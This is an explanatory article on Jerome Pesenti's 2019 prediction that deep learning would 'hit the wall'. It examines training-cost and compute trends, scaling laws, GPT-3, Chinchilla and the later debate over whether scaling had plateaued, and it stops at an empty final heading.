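# Jerome Pesenti's 2019 claim that deep learning would soon "hit the wall"

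## What Pesenti said and what he meant

In December 2019 Jerome Pesenti, then the head of artificial intelligence at Facebook, told Will Knight of Wired magazine that his field was going to "hit the wall". The cost of the largest AI experiments was rising tenfold a year, he said, and nobody could afford experiments costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review backed by many governments, estimates that companies now spend hundreds of millions of dollars to develop a leading model. It also estimates that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, well below the tenfold growth Pesenti described.

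When Facebook hired Pesenti in January 2018, SiliconANGLE's *AI research guru Yann LeCun shifts role at Facebook* reported that he had been chief technology officer of IBM's big-data group, where he helped lead the development of the Watson AI system, and then chief executive of BenevolentTech. BenevolentTech was the technology arm of BenevolentAI, a British startup that uses machine learning to look for new drugs, and City AM's *Facebook hires Jerome Pesenti* uses the parent company's name. At Facebook he took over the research lab from its founder, Yann LeCun, and also took charge of the group that put AI into products. Quartz's *Yann LeCun is stepping down as Facebook's head of AI research* reported that the company had created the job so that one person would oversee both. When Pesenti spoke about cost, he was therefore in charge of large experiments at one of the few companies rich enough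 to run them.

Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside a model (its parameters) so that the model makes fewer errors on a large set of examples. *Compute* is the amount of calculation this takes, usually counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A *training run* is the single long calculation that produces a model, and *scaling* means training larger models on more data with more compute. In the interview, Pesenti said "experiment", which could also mean a whole project with many trial runs. He probably meant a single training run, because six months later he made the same point about "training runs".

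### The answer in Wired

Knight asked about compute that doubles every three and a half months. The figure comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which analyzed the largest training runs since 2012 and found a doubling time of 3.4 months and a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. That rate gives about three and a half doublings a year, or roughly 11-fold growth, which is why Pesenti's reply says "tenfold a year".

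Pesenti began by agreeing that deep learning works best when researchers can scale it up, according to Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down*. But Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP* quotes him as saying that the rate of progress "is not sustainable", because the cost of top experiments goes up tenfold each year. An experiment might now cost seven figures, he said, "but it's not going to go to nine or 10 figures", because nobody can afford that. "It means that at some point we're going to hit the wall," he said.

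OpenAI had measured compute, but Pesenti spoke of cost. The two grow at the same rate only if the price of a unit of compute stays constant, and chips usually give more computation per dollar over time.

Pesenti did not say "soon" in his answer. The word comes from Wired's headline, and other sites repeated it. Changelog used it in *Facebook's AI chief says the field will soon 'hit the wall'*, a link post for software developers, and asked whether this was the beginning of the end for an AI hype cycle. Pesenti said "at some point", which commits him to very little, but his next sentence, "In many ways we already have", is a stronger claim than "soon". He then qualified it, saying that some areas had not reached the limit of scaling, though most were getting to a point where researchers had to weigh costs against benefits and get the most out of the compute they had. The headline's "soon"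 therefore hardly distorted his answer.

His numbers also imply a date, though he said "at some point". If costs rise tenfold each year, an experiment that costs $3 million at the end of 2019 would cost $30 million at the end of 2020, $300 million at the end of 2021 and $3 billion at the end of 2022. Any other seven-figure cost would also reach nine figures within two years and ten within three. If nobody could pay nine figures, the trend had to break by the end of 2021. He didn't mention eight-figure experiments, which cost from $10 million to $100 million, so he neither predicted them nor ruled them out.

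### The same argument in July 2019 and June 2020

Pesenti had made a version of this argument five months earlier, at a conference in July 2019. According to VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019), he said that the growing need for compute was keeping him up at night, and that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment. This limit is lower than the one in his Wired answer, and close to what the companies were then spending. He was also clearer about what would happen at the limit, saying that more compute still brought gains and that he expected the field to keep using more of it, but with slower growth, since "you cannot keep pace with 10 times a year".

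Without quoting Pesenti, VentureBeat's reporter gives Pluribus, a poker program that Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University presented the same day, as an example of progress without much compute. Facebook's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6-player poker* (2019) puts the cost of training it at under $150 of cloud computing, for eight days on one 64-core server without graphics chips. Copies of the program played one another, at first at random. After each hand, the program worked out how much better one player's other options would have done and raised the probability of the better ones. It treated similar situations as identical to keep the problem small. During matches, it refined this rough strategy by searching a few moves ahead. In 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time, Pluribus won about five big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) per hundred hands, a decisive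 margin.

Facebook called Pluribus "powerful evidence" that new methods with modest resources can drive leading research, and contrasted it with other milestone systems that had cost millions of dollars to train. The evidence is good for poker, but it is doubtful that it extends to the systems Pesenti was worried about. Poker has fixed rules, and a computer can generate as many practice hands as training requires. The training, as Facebook described it, also used no neural network, so Pluribus is weak evidence of how cheaply deep learning models for language or images can be trained.

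*Green AI* (2019), a paper that made a similar case that summer, asked researchers to value efficiency as well as accuracy and held that models were growing much faster than their performance. It cited Facebook researchers who had trained an image classifier on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of training images. Each tenfold increase in data therefore adds the same number of percentage points as the last one, at about ten times the price. This is the "cost benefit" problem that Pesenti raised with Knight, and it arises well before anyone runs out of money.

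Pesenti's fullest account of what he meant is in a long conversation that the investor Matt Turck published in June 2020 (Turck 2020, *Facebook as an AI company*). Pesenti said that "scale works", and that the size of the gains still surprised many experts, including him. The top models were growing tenfold each year in size and hardware use, and he argued that every exponential stops at some point, if only because it would otherwise use up all the atoms in the universe. He said of his claim that the field would hit a wall, "I was just stating the obvious", meaning that tenfold growth would not last. Meanwhile, Facebook was working on more efficient models and different kinds of hardware, and he was still pushing his team to find the next advance through scaling. He also told Turck that no "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding like those of earlier decades, was coming any time soon.

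This claim is milder than the one in Wired, and Pesenti did not stick to it throughout the conversation. When Turck asked about costs in the millions, Pesenti replied that single training runs of the most advanced systems had reached that level, and that this was not sustainable even for companies like Facebook. This was a judgment about budgets rather than a truism about exponentials, and he had now made it three times in a year.

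### His doubts about human-level AI

Pesenti was also skeptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and readers have often confused this with his claim about deep learning. "I don't believe in AGI," he says in Kahn (2020), *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*. He argued that human intelligence is not one general-purpose system, and he preferred narrower goals, such as software that learns from less data. In May 2020 he wrote on Twitter that Elon Musk had no idea what he was talking about on AI and that "there is no such thing as AGI" (The Independent, *Elon Musk tweets 'Facebook sucks' at company's Head of AI after criticism*). He told Turck that human intelligence is suited to survival on one planet, and that nobody had a good idea when machines would match it.

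Pesenti's skepticism about AGI doesn't depend on what a training run costs. He could still have called AGI a confused idea if budgets were unlimited, and someone who expected human-level AI within ten years could still have thought the spending trend unaffordable. The two claims are easy to confuse because he made both in the Wired interview, where he also said that deep learning lacks common sense and works more by matching patterns than by understanding. Pesenti himself kept the claims separate. After he left the company, he was excited by large language models and still skeptical of the term "AGI", according to *Jerome Pesenti*, a Weights & Biases page for a later podcast.

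The word "wall" has added to the confusion. *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* (Lovely, 2026) credits the phrase to a March 2022 essay by the AI skeptic Gary Marcus, but Pesenti had used it more than two years earlier. Marcus had already written in *Deep Learning*, in January 2018, that the technique "may well be approaching a wall". He was writing about the method's capabilities, though, while Pesenti was talking about its cost.

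### The argument in steps

Without the remarks on human intelligence, the claim comes to this:

1. Larger training runs produce better systems, so the leading companies will want to keep enlarging them.
2. The cost of the largest runs rises about tenfold a year, from seven figures in late 2019.
3. Nobody can afford a run that costs nine or ten figures.
4. So the growth in spending must break within two or three years.
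5. When it breaks, the field has to rely on efficiency for gains that it used to buy with more compute.

Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3 by arithmetic. The two readings of "the wall" first differ at step 5. If the wall is a limit on spending, the bills stop growing tenfold a year, and AI improves more slowly or by other means. If it is a limit on progress, AI stops improving.

Much of the press took it in the second sense. Mic wrote that AI in its current form was "reaching its maximum capacity". Analytics India Magazine's *Facebook's AI Head Is Wrong. No, We Will NOT Hit The Wall* asked whether this was all the field could achieve, and answered that researchers always find a way around obstacles. (It also gave the sums he called unaffordable as eight or nine figures, a tenth of what he had said.) Much of that rebuttal does not address his claim, since he had not said that progress would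 end. Its point about specialized AI chips is stronger, because cheaper compute would weaken steps 2 and 3.

Pesenti's wording gave these readers some excuse. He called "the rate of progress" unsustainable, not the rate of spending, and "the limit of scaling" can easily mean a point past which more compute no longer helps. Still, the first reading fits far more of what he said. In July he had predicted that compute would grow more slowly but gains would continue. In the Wired interview he said that the field was "still progressing fast". Fudzilla's *AI about to hit a wall* (2019) quotes that line, although its headline suggests the opposite. He also advised getting more out of existing compute, which assumes that further gains are possible. Progress would stop only if the other sources of improvement failed too. OpenAI had listed two besides compute, better algorithms and more data, and Pesenti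 never argued that either was running out.

The first reading is also easier to defend. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a policy paper from Georgetown University, reached much the same conclusion two years later, that the growth rate OpenAI had measured could not last long. Part of this is obvious, since ten more years of tenfold annual growth would have raised the cost of a $3 million training run to $30 quadrillion, hundreds of times the yearly output of the world economy.

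Step 3, the claim that nobody will pay a particular price, is not at all obvious, and slower cost growth would not make it true. Even if costs had only tripled each year from $3 million, they would have passed $100 million in a little over three years and $1 billion in a little over five. Pesenti could therefore be wrong about what companies would spend even if he was right that tenfold growth would end.

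## Whether costs rose tenfold a year

Pesenti's argument depends on the cost of the largest training runs rising about tenfold a year. That figure comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute*, which covers a small and unusual set of systems.

### How OpenAI measured the trend

OpenAI picked well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough published detail to estimate that compute. It included 15 systems, according to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for a day (about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP).

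When a paper described its network fully, OpenAI counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their top speed, the days of training and an assumed rate of use, typically 33%. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier at the start of the series, the direct count gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, and the chip method gives 0.0058, based on two graphics cards running for five to six days. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a series that spans a factor of 300,000.

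AlphaGo Zero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017, is at the other end, having used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of computation. Computation doubled a little over 18 times in the five years between the two systems, or once every 3.4 months. That is a yearly factor of 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5.

### From compute to cost

To turn this into growth in cost, one has to allow for cheaper computation:

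cost growth = compute growth ÷ price-performance growth

Price-performance is the amount of compute a dollar buys. If the largest training run uses ten times as much compute as last year's and price-performance has doubled, the cost rises fivefold.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, did this calculation 17 months before the Wired interview, as a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts. Carey assumed that compute gets ten times cheaper every 4 years (the long-run trend) to every 12 years (the recent one), so that a dollar buys between 1.2 and 1.8 times as much each year. Dividing 11.5 by those numbers gives cost growth of 6.5 to 9.5 times a year. Pesenti's "tenfold" was therefore somewhat high as a statement about dollars, even if OpenAI's trend was still running in 2019. (Carey's own result, a tenfold rise every 1.1 to 1.4 years, is slightly too slow. The footnoted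 formula treats 0.97 years per tenfold rise as 0.97 tenfold rises per year, and the corrected range is about 1.05 to 1.3 years.)

Carey also estimated how long spending could keep up with the trend, starting from a rough figure of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and its trial runs. A company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment, about what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year, could stay on the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could do so for five to six years if it spent 1% of GDP, and much cheaper specialized chips might add another three or four. So a private company would have to fall behind the trend by about early 2023, even with a budget 200 times the $100 million that Pesenti thought out of reach. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* argued that people who had underestimated the growth of compute had probably also overestimated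 how sustainable it was.

Not everyone agreed. Carey quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had recently told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing hardware technology.

### When the trend broke

The trend in OpenAI's chart had stopped holding before Pesenti spoke. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added later systems to the chart and found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that held the record in 2020, took only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which came out 31 months earlier. At the old rate, compute would have doubled nine times in those 31 months, a rise of more than 500-fold.

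Lyzhov estimated that getting back to the trend line in 2021 would have taken a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. That is probably conservative, since compounding from AlphaGo Zero itself gives a factor of over 3,000. Pesenti had said nobody could afford costs of this kind, and no known run at the time came close to them.

A reader of Lyzhov's post objected that AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, might have continued the trend. An earlier calculation had put its training compute at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than ten times that of AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov replied that this calculation assumed all 600 versions of the program had trained for the full 14 days, although DeepMind had added versions during that time and stopped training the old ones. Lyzhov estimated about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly the same as AlphaGo Zero,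 and another reader's correction reduced this to 6 × 10^22.

The break looks even sharper in dollars. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. The $35 million figure is close to what AlphaGo Zero would have cost at Google's public rental prices, and Carey guessed that Google's internal cost for the final run was nearer $3 million. Tenfold annual growth would have multiplied the cost of the largest run by almost 400 between 2017 and 2020. Instead, the cost fell if the $35 million estimate is used, and hardly changed if Carey's is used.

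AlphaGo Zero is hard to compare with other models, though, because most of its compute went into simulating games to produce training data. The research institute Epoch AI therefore excluded it and the related AlphaGo Master when it reexamined the trend in 2024. Among models that ranked in the top ten for compute at their release, compute growth slowed to 4.2-fold a year after about 2018. Including the two Go programs lowers the later rate to 3.3-fold. Epoch AI could only date the slowdown to between October 2016 and August 2019, but that whole range is before the Wired interview.

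Pesenti's number is more plausible if it refers to language models. Epoch AI also found that the compute behind notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024. Growth among the very largest slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when they had caught up with the biggest systems of other kinds. Somebody watching language models in 2019 would have seen compute growing close to tenfold a year and costs rising nearly as fast. But much of that growth was catching up, because these models had started far below the most expensive work in the field.

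Using a larger dataset, Sevilla and colleagues found nearly the same trend as OpenAI for the same years, with compute doubling every 3.7 months. The explanation they favor for this steep trend is that it combines two groups of systems. Compute for ordinary systems doubled every five or six months throughout. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies began to fund projects about a hundred times bigger, whose compute then doubled only about every ten months, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. Fitting a single line to both groups makes the one-time jump in budgets look like steady growth. The split is partly a matter of judgment, because the large group has only 16 to 20 systems and the researchers first picked them out by eye.

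Nobody has established what caused the slowdown. Sevilla and colleagues list as possible causes the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting one model across very many chips, limited budgets, and large runs that companies kept secret. Epoch AI suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, and that growth slowed once developers needed large dedicated clusters, but it has little confidence in this. Growth did slow, as Pesenti predicted, but of these explanations only the budget limit matches the one he gave.

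### What a training run costs

So far the dollar figures have been rough, and they mix different ways of pricing a run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, separate them:

- **Purchase.** This is the price of all the chips, servers and networking that the run needs, paid up front.
- **Wear.** Hardware keeps most of its value after a run, so this method charges only the value lost during it, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip is worth about 72% of its price after a year, because better chips have come out. A $100 million cluster that trains one model for three months loses about $8 million.
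- **Rental.** This multiplies the hours of chip use by a cloud provider's price. It comes out about twice as high as wear on average, and probably overstates what leading developers pay, since they own their hardware or negotiate private rates.

The hardware used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost about $800 million to buy, but the final training run accounted for only about $40 million in hardware wear and electricity. Including trial runs and other experiments raises the hardware wear to $90 million. These figures exclude researchers' pay, which made up 29% to 49% of the full development cost in the four projects that Cottier and colleagues examined.

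GPT-4's training run cost eight or nine figures, depending on how the cost is calculated. Pesenti never said which kind of cost he meant, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 contradicts his claim that nobody would pay nine figures. His "seven figures" would fit OpenAI's 2018 remark that the largest runs used hardware bought for single-digit millions of dollars, and that the cost was much lower when spread over the hardware's life.

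The growth rate depends little on how cost is measured. Cottier and colleagues took 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost. The cost of hardware wear and electricity rose 2.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), and rental and purchase costs both rose 2.5-fold. Without models trained on Google's own chips, which have no market price, the 2.4-fold figure rises to about 3.

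The estimates for single models are much less certain, and can be off by a factor of three or four. For OPT-175B, a language model from Meta (Facebook's parent company), the training log implies a cost of about $2 million, while Cottier and colleagues' methods give $0.7 million based on hardware wear or $1.5 million based on rental prices. However, if every estimate were off by the same proportion, the growth rate would not change, and no plausible error would raise it from 2.4 times a year to 10.

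Cottier and colleagues projected from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 that the most expensive publicly announced training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

### Growth since 2020

More recent figures are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that since 2020 the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. It also estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The formula roughly holds, since 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4.

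Spending on hardware purchases can grow more slowly than this, because developers also run their chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Dividing by that growth as well gives a rise in purchase costs of about 2.4-fold a year. But runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends leading models will reach that length around 2027. After that, developers will have to buy chips faster or accept slower growth in compute.

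The gap between 2.4 and 3.5 probably comes mostly from the choice of models and years. Cottier and colleagues started their trend line in late 2015, so it includes the expensive game-playing projects and the flat years that followed. A trend line that starts in 2020 leaves out that plateau and covers the language-model boom. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still gave 2.4-fold as the growth in spending on large models, which suggests that the two figures are different fits to similar data rather than evidence of a sudden acceleration.

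Small differences in a yearly rate compound quickly, so both rates are worth checking against actual runs. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and Epoch AI puts the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. Compute therefore rose about 1,700-fold in five years, or 4.3-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's range of four to six.

The highest known cost of a training run has only doubled each year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run to date in Epoch AI's database, and by July 2026 the record was only about ten times the cost of GPT-4, which implies roughly $400 million. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have brought it to about $740 million by then, and 3.5-fold to about $2.6 billion. Some of the shortfall may be due to missing data, because the chart covers only runs that Epoch AI can price and stays flat if a company trains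 something larger without giving details. Still, the public estimates did not yet include a billion-dollar run half a year before Cottier and colleagues' date for one.

None of these rates is close to tenfold. Even total compute spending at the leading companies, which covers far more than single training runs, is growing only fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Brockman's forecast that the old trend would continue for five more years was badly wrong. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used a little over a hundred times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but the trend would have required more than 500,000 times as much by then. Pesenti was right that tenfold growth would not last, although for the largest runs it had already stopped when he described it as the current rate.

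## What larger models delivered from GPT-3 on

By the early 2020s, compute for the largest training runs was growing much more slowly than in the 2010s. If the wall limited progress as well as spending, AI should have stalled around then. Weeks after the Wired interview, researchers at OpenAI published a formula for how much extra compute improves a model.

### What ten times the compute buys

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. (A token is a word or part of one.) A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its error, called the loss, is high when it gives the right token a low probability. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss follows a power law, provided that model size and data grow along with compute:

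L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant of about 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

These returns are poor, which fits the "cost benefit" problem Pesenti had raised with Knight, but they shrink smoothly instead of suddenly stopping. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend in their largest models, though they noted that the loss has to level off somewhere above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, includes that floor in the formula and treats such laws as local fits to data rather than universal theorems. So in January 2020 the formula could not guarantee that the next tenfold increase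 would work, and nobody knew what a model with an 11% lower loss would be able to do.

### GPT-3

OpenAI had an answer to both questions by May. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token. OpenAI trained it and seven smaller versions on 300 billion tokens each. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The loss stayed close to the power law over another hundredfold increase in compute.

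Until then, developers had usually adapted a language model to each new task by training it further on thousands of labeled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues instead put a few examples of the task, typically 10 to 100, into the text that GPT-3 was to continue, and left its parameters alone. The results were very uneven:

| Test | Task | GPT-3 with a few examples | Best earlier system |
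|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Guess the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA | Answer factual questions | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| RACE-h | Answer high-school reading questions | 46.8% | 90.0% |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | 76.1% |

The LAMBADA result matters most here because other researchers had already used that test to argue that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Doubling the size of the best model had improved the score by only 1.5%. GPT-3 then beat the record by 18 points. Some of the test passages were in its training data, but its score on the others was within half a point of the full result. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 had to answer from memory, yet it beat a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents.

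Arithmetic is an even better example of how a small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right, while the next-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got less than 10%. Memorization can't explain much of this difference, since a search of the training data found only 17 of 2,000 test additions. GPT-3 used about 14 times as much compute as the smaller version, which should lower the loss by only about 12% according to Kaplan's formula.

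GPT-3 also failed at things people find easy. Its score on WiC was no better than guessing, its longer texts contradicted themselves, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Its developers, Brown and colleagues, suspected that some of these failures came from the training method. They wrote that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits" and suggested adding images, human feedback, or reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

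### The case for a wall

Two months after GPT-3, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald et al., 2020) made the most detailed case that Pesenti was right. It first argued from theory that deep learning works best with more parameters than data points, so the parameters have to grow with the data, and compute grows with the square of the data. Halving a statistical error takes at least four times as much data and therefore at least 16 times as much compute, which means that compute grows at least with the fourth power of performance.

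They then collected 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and recognizing names in text, and compared each system's error with its compute where the papers gave enough detail. Compute grew much faster with performance than the theoretical minimum. On ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, it grew with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took about 500 times as much compute. For object detection, translation and name recognition, the power was around 50.

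The best ImageNet systems had an error rate of 11.5% and cost about $1 million to train. Extending these curves to a 5% error rate gave a cost of $100 billion if compute kept growing as a power of performance, and $10^19 if it grew exponentially, an assumption that fit the data about as well. Thompson and colleagues, who did not expect anyone to pay such sums, used them to show how much more efficient the field had to become. They concluded that it would either find cheaper methods or stagnate.

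The dollar figures are very sensitive to the choice of curve. Two curves that fit the past about equally well differ by a factor of 100 million at the first target. The $100 billion figure also matches a second, steeper estimate for ImageNet, based on the hardware that researchers reported using. In that estimate, compute grows with roughly the 14th power of performance. With the ninth power, the same improvement takes about 1,800 times as much compute, or roughly $2 billion. For question answering, the power curve put the cost of reaching a 2% error rate at only $10 million.

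Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, defends the "scaling hypothesis" that simple networks become ever more intelligent given enough compute and varied data. Replying to *Preprint The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, an Alignment Forum post about the paper, Gwern complained that Thompson and colleagues had taken scattered results from the literature and ignored controlled experiments that gradually enlarge a single design. The paper's 2020 version indeed does not cite Kaplan and colleagues. The criticism is fair because published systems differ in many ways besides compute, and compute explained only 43% of the variation in ImageNet results.

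But the controlled experiments also imply that compute requirements rise steeply. An exponent of 0.050 means that compute grows with the 20th power of performance, if performance is the inverse of the loss, and that is steeper than the ImageNet curve. The disagreement is about how much each improvement is worth. On a fixed test such as ImageNet, cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% gives a better image classifier and little else, whereas a lower loss in a language model can bring abilities that nobody trained it for. Thompson and colleagues also made their forecast conditional on progress "along current lines", and much of the field soon moved to general language models.

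Specialists were divided when the group repeated its argument in IEEE Spectrum magazine in 2021. In AIhub's discussion *Are deep learning's returns diminishing?* (2021), Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University called the article misleading about specialized chips, because Google ran all its computation on them and would otherwise pay at least ten times as much. He still thought brute force was "definitely hitting diminishing returns", and said he would be amazed if the field was still spending this kind of money in ten years. Stephen Hanson of Rutgers University thought the article was "way too premature" and guessed that deep learning was less than 10% of the way through its development. Five years later, Hanson's guess looks much better.

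### Getting more out of the same compute

Researchers did get much more out of their compute, as Pesenti had advised. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the paper behind OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, found that matching AlexNet's 2012 accuracy in 2019 took 44 times less compute than the original had used, a halving about every 16 months. Newer designs needed fewer passes through the training images and generally fewer operations per pass. Part of the gain came from removing waste, since it would be 30-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped training at 62 passes. Thompson and colleagues knew of this result but doubted that it carried over to the most advanced systems, for which nobody has yet found a way to use so little compute.

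A later saving did apply to the largest models. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on bigger models: with ten times the compute, 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that this was wrong. They fitted the loss to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

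L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a model that is too small and for too little training data. Since compute is roughly 6ND, a fixed budget forces a trade-off between model size and data. It is best to increase both at about the same rate, by a factor of 3.2 each for ten times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated the loss of short training runs from intermediate points in longer ones, where the loss is higher than in a run planned to end there. This had made bigger models look like a better use of compute than more data.

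The Google DeepMind researchers tested their rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as the company's existing model, Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, over seven points more than Gopher. It also takes much less compute to run because it is a quarter of Gopher's size.

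*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the new rule was worth as much as 1.75 times the compute for a model the size of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and four times for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. GPT-3 was trained on only about 1.7 tokens per parameter, and the rule recommends about 20, so OpenAI could have trained a better model for the same money. Developers have since gone well past 20. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they deliberately train small models for longer than the rule advises, because the rule minimizes the loss for a given training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards.

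Companies kept enlarging their training runs as algorithms became more efficient, though Pesenti's argument might suggest that efficiency would replace scaling. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* cites Epoch AI's estimates that compute has grown fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these are equivalent to 12-fold annual growth in compute with unchanged methods. If the estimates are right, the largest runs improved about as fast as if the old tenfold trend had never ended, at a far lower cost. The threefold figure is probably the less reliable of the two, since the AlexNet comparison implies only 1.7-fold a year and Thompson and colleagues' own data about 2.2-fold, though both cover image classification in earlier years.

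### Pesenti's view in December 2022

After leaving Meta, Pesenti discussed large models on a Weights & Biases podcast published in December 2022. "Scale is working amazingly well," he said. He was "blown away" by the latest systems and would not have guessed a year earlier that they would come so far. He thought that Gary Marcus overdid his criticism and that anyone who denied the progress looked a bit like a fool. But he also put the field at 1% of the way to human intelligence and complained that the models were biased and hard to control.

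He still thought cost was a problem. Shortly before he left, Meta had switched on one of the world's biggest computing clusters for AI, which he called "staggeringly expensive". He worried that so few organizations could afford this kind of research, but he saw no way to avoid it "given how well it works". He also thought the field was still wasteful and could become more efficient. His example was Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator that came out soon after OpenAI's DALL-E and could run on his own computer.

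By then he clearly did not believe that progress had hit a wall. He was surprised by how much the spending had achieved, a question he had left open in 2019. He also agreed with Yann LeCun that reinforcement learning was losing importance, because it gives a model little more than a yes-or-no signal, while predicting text uses all the data. But two years later, reinforcement learning was central to the field's next advance.

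### The dispute of late 2024

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and Kaplan's law describes this stage. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, a post from the newsletter Obsolete, calls Sutskever perhaps the most influential proponent of the scaling hypothesis, so his remark carried weight. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to wider reports of a slowdown by writing on X that "there is no wall". Marcus, who had argued in April that language models were reaching diminishing returns, felt vindicated.

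Early in 2025, Marcus argued in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that if scaling had run out, many companies would reach about the same level and have to compete on price. By then, the Chinese company DeepSeek had more or less matched OpenAI's o1, and OpenAI had cut its prices. But the same thing would happen if rivals learned quickly from one another while the best models kept improving, so it is weak evidence that the best models have stopped improving. Marcus conceded that his 2022 essay about a wall had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for researching and writing reports, might work.

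Both o1 and Deep Research came from a change in training method. A *reasoning model* starts as an ordinary pretrained model. Its developers then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers they can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and the model learns to write out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, two months before Sutskever's remark.

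*Will scaling work?*, an essay written about eight months after GPT-4 came out, had explained why this might work when it had not worked before. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model finds, so it can't improve a model that never succeeds. But if a model solves one problem in 100, training can strengthen whatever led to that success, and the rate may rise to ten in 100 and then to 90. Larger pretraining runs therefore made the new method possible, even if they were no longer the best use of additional money.

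### How much is scale and how much is method

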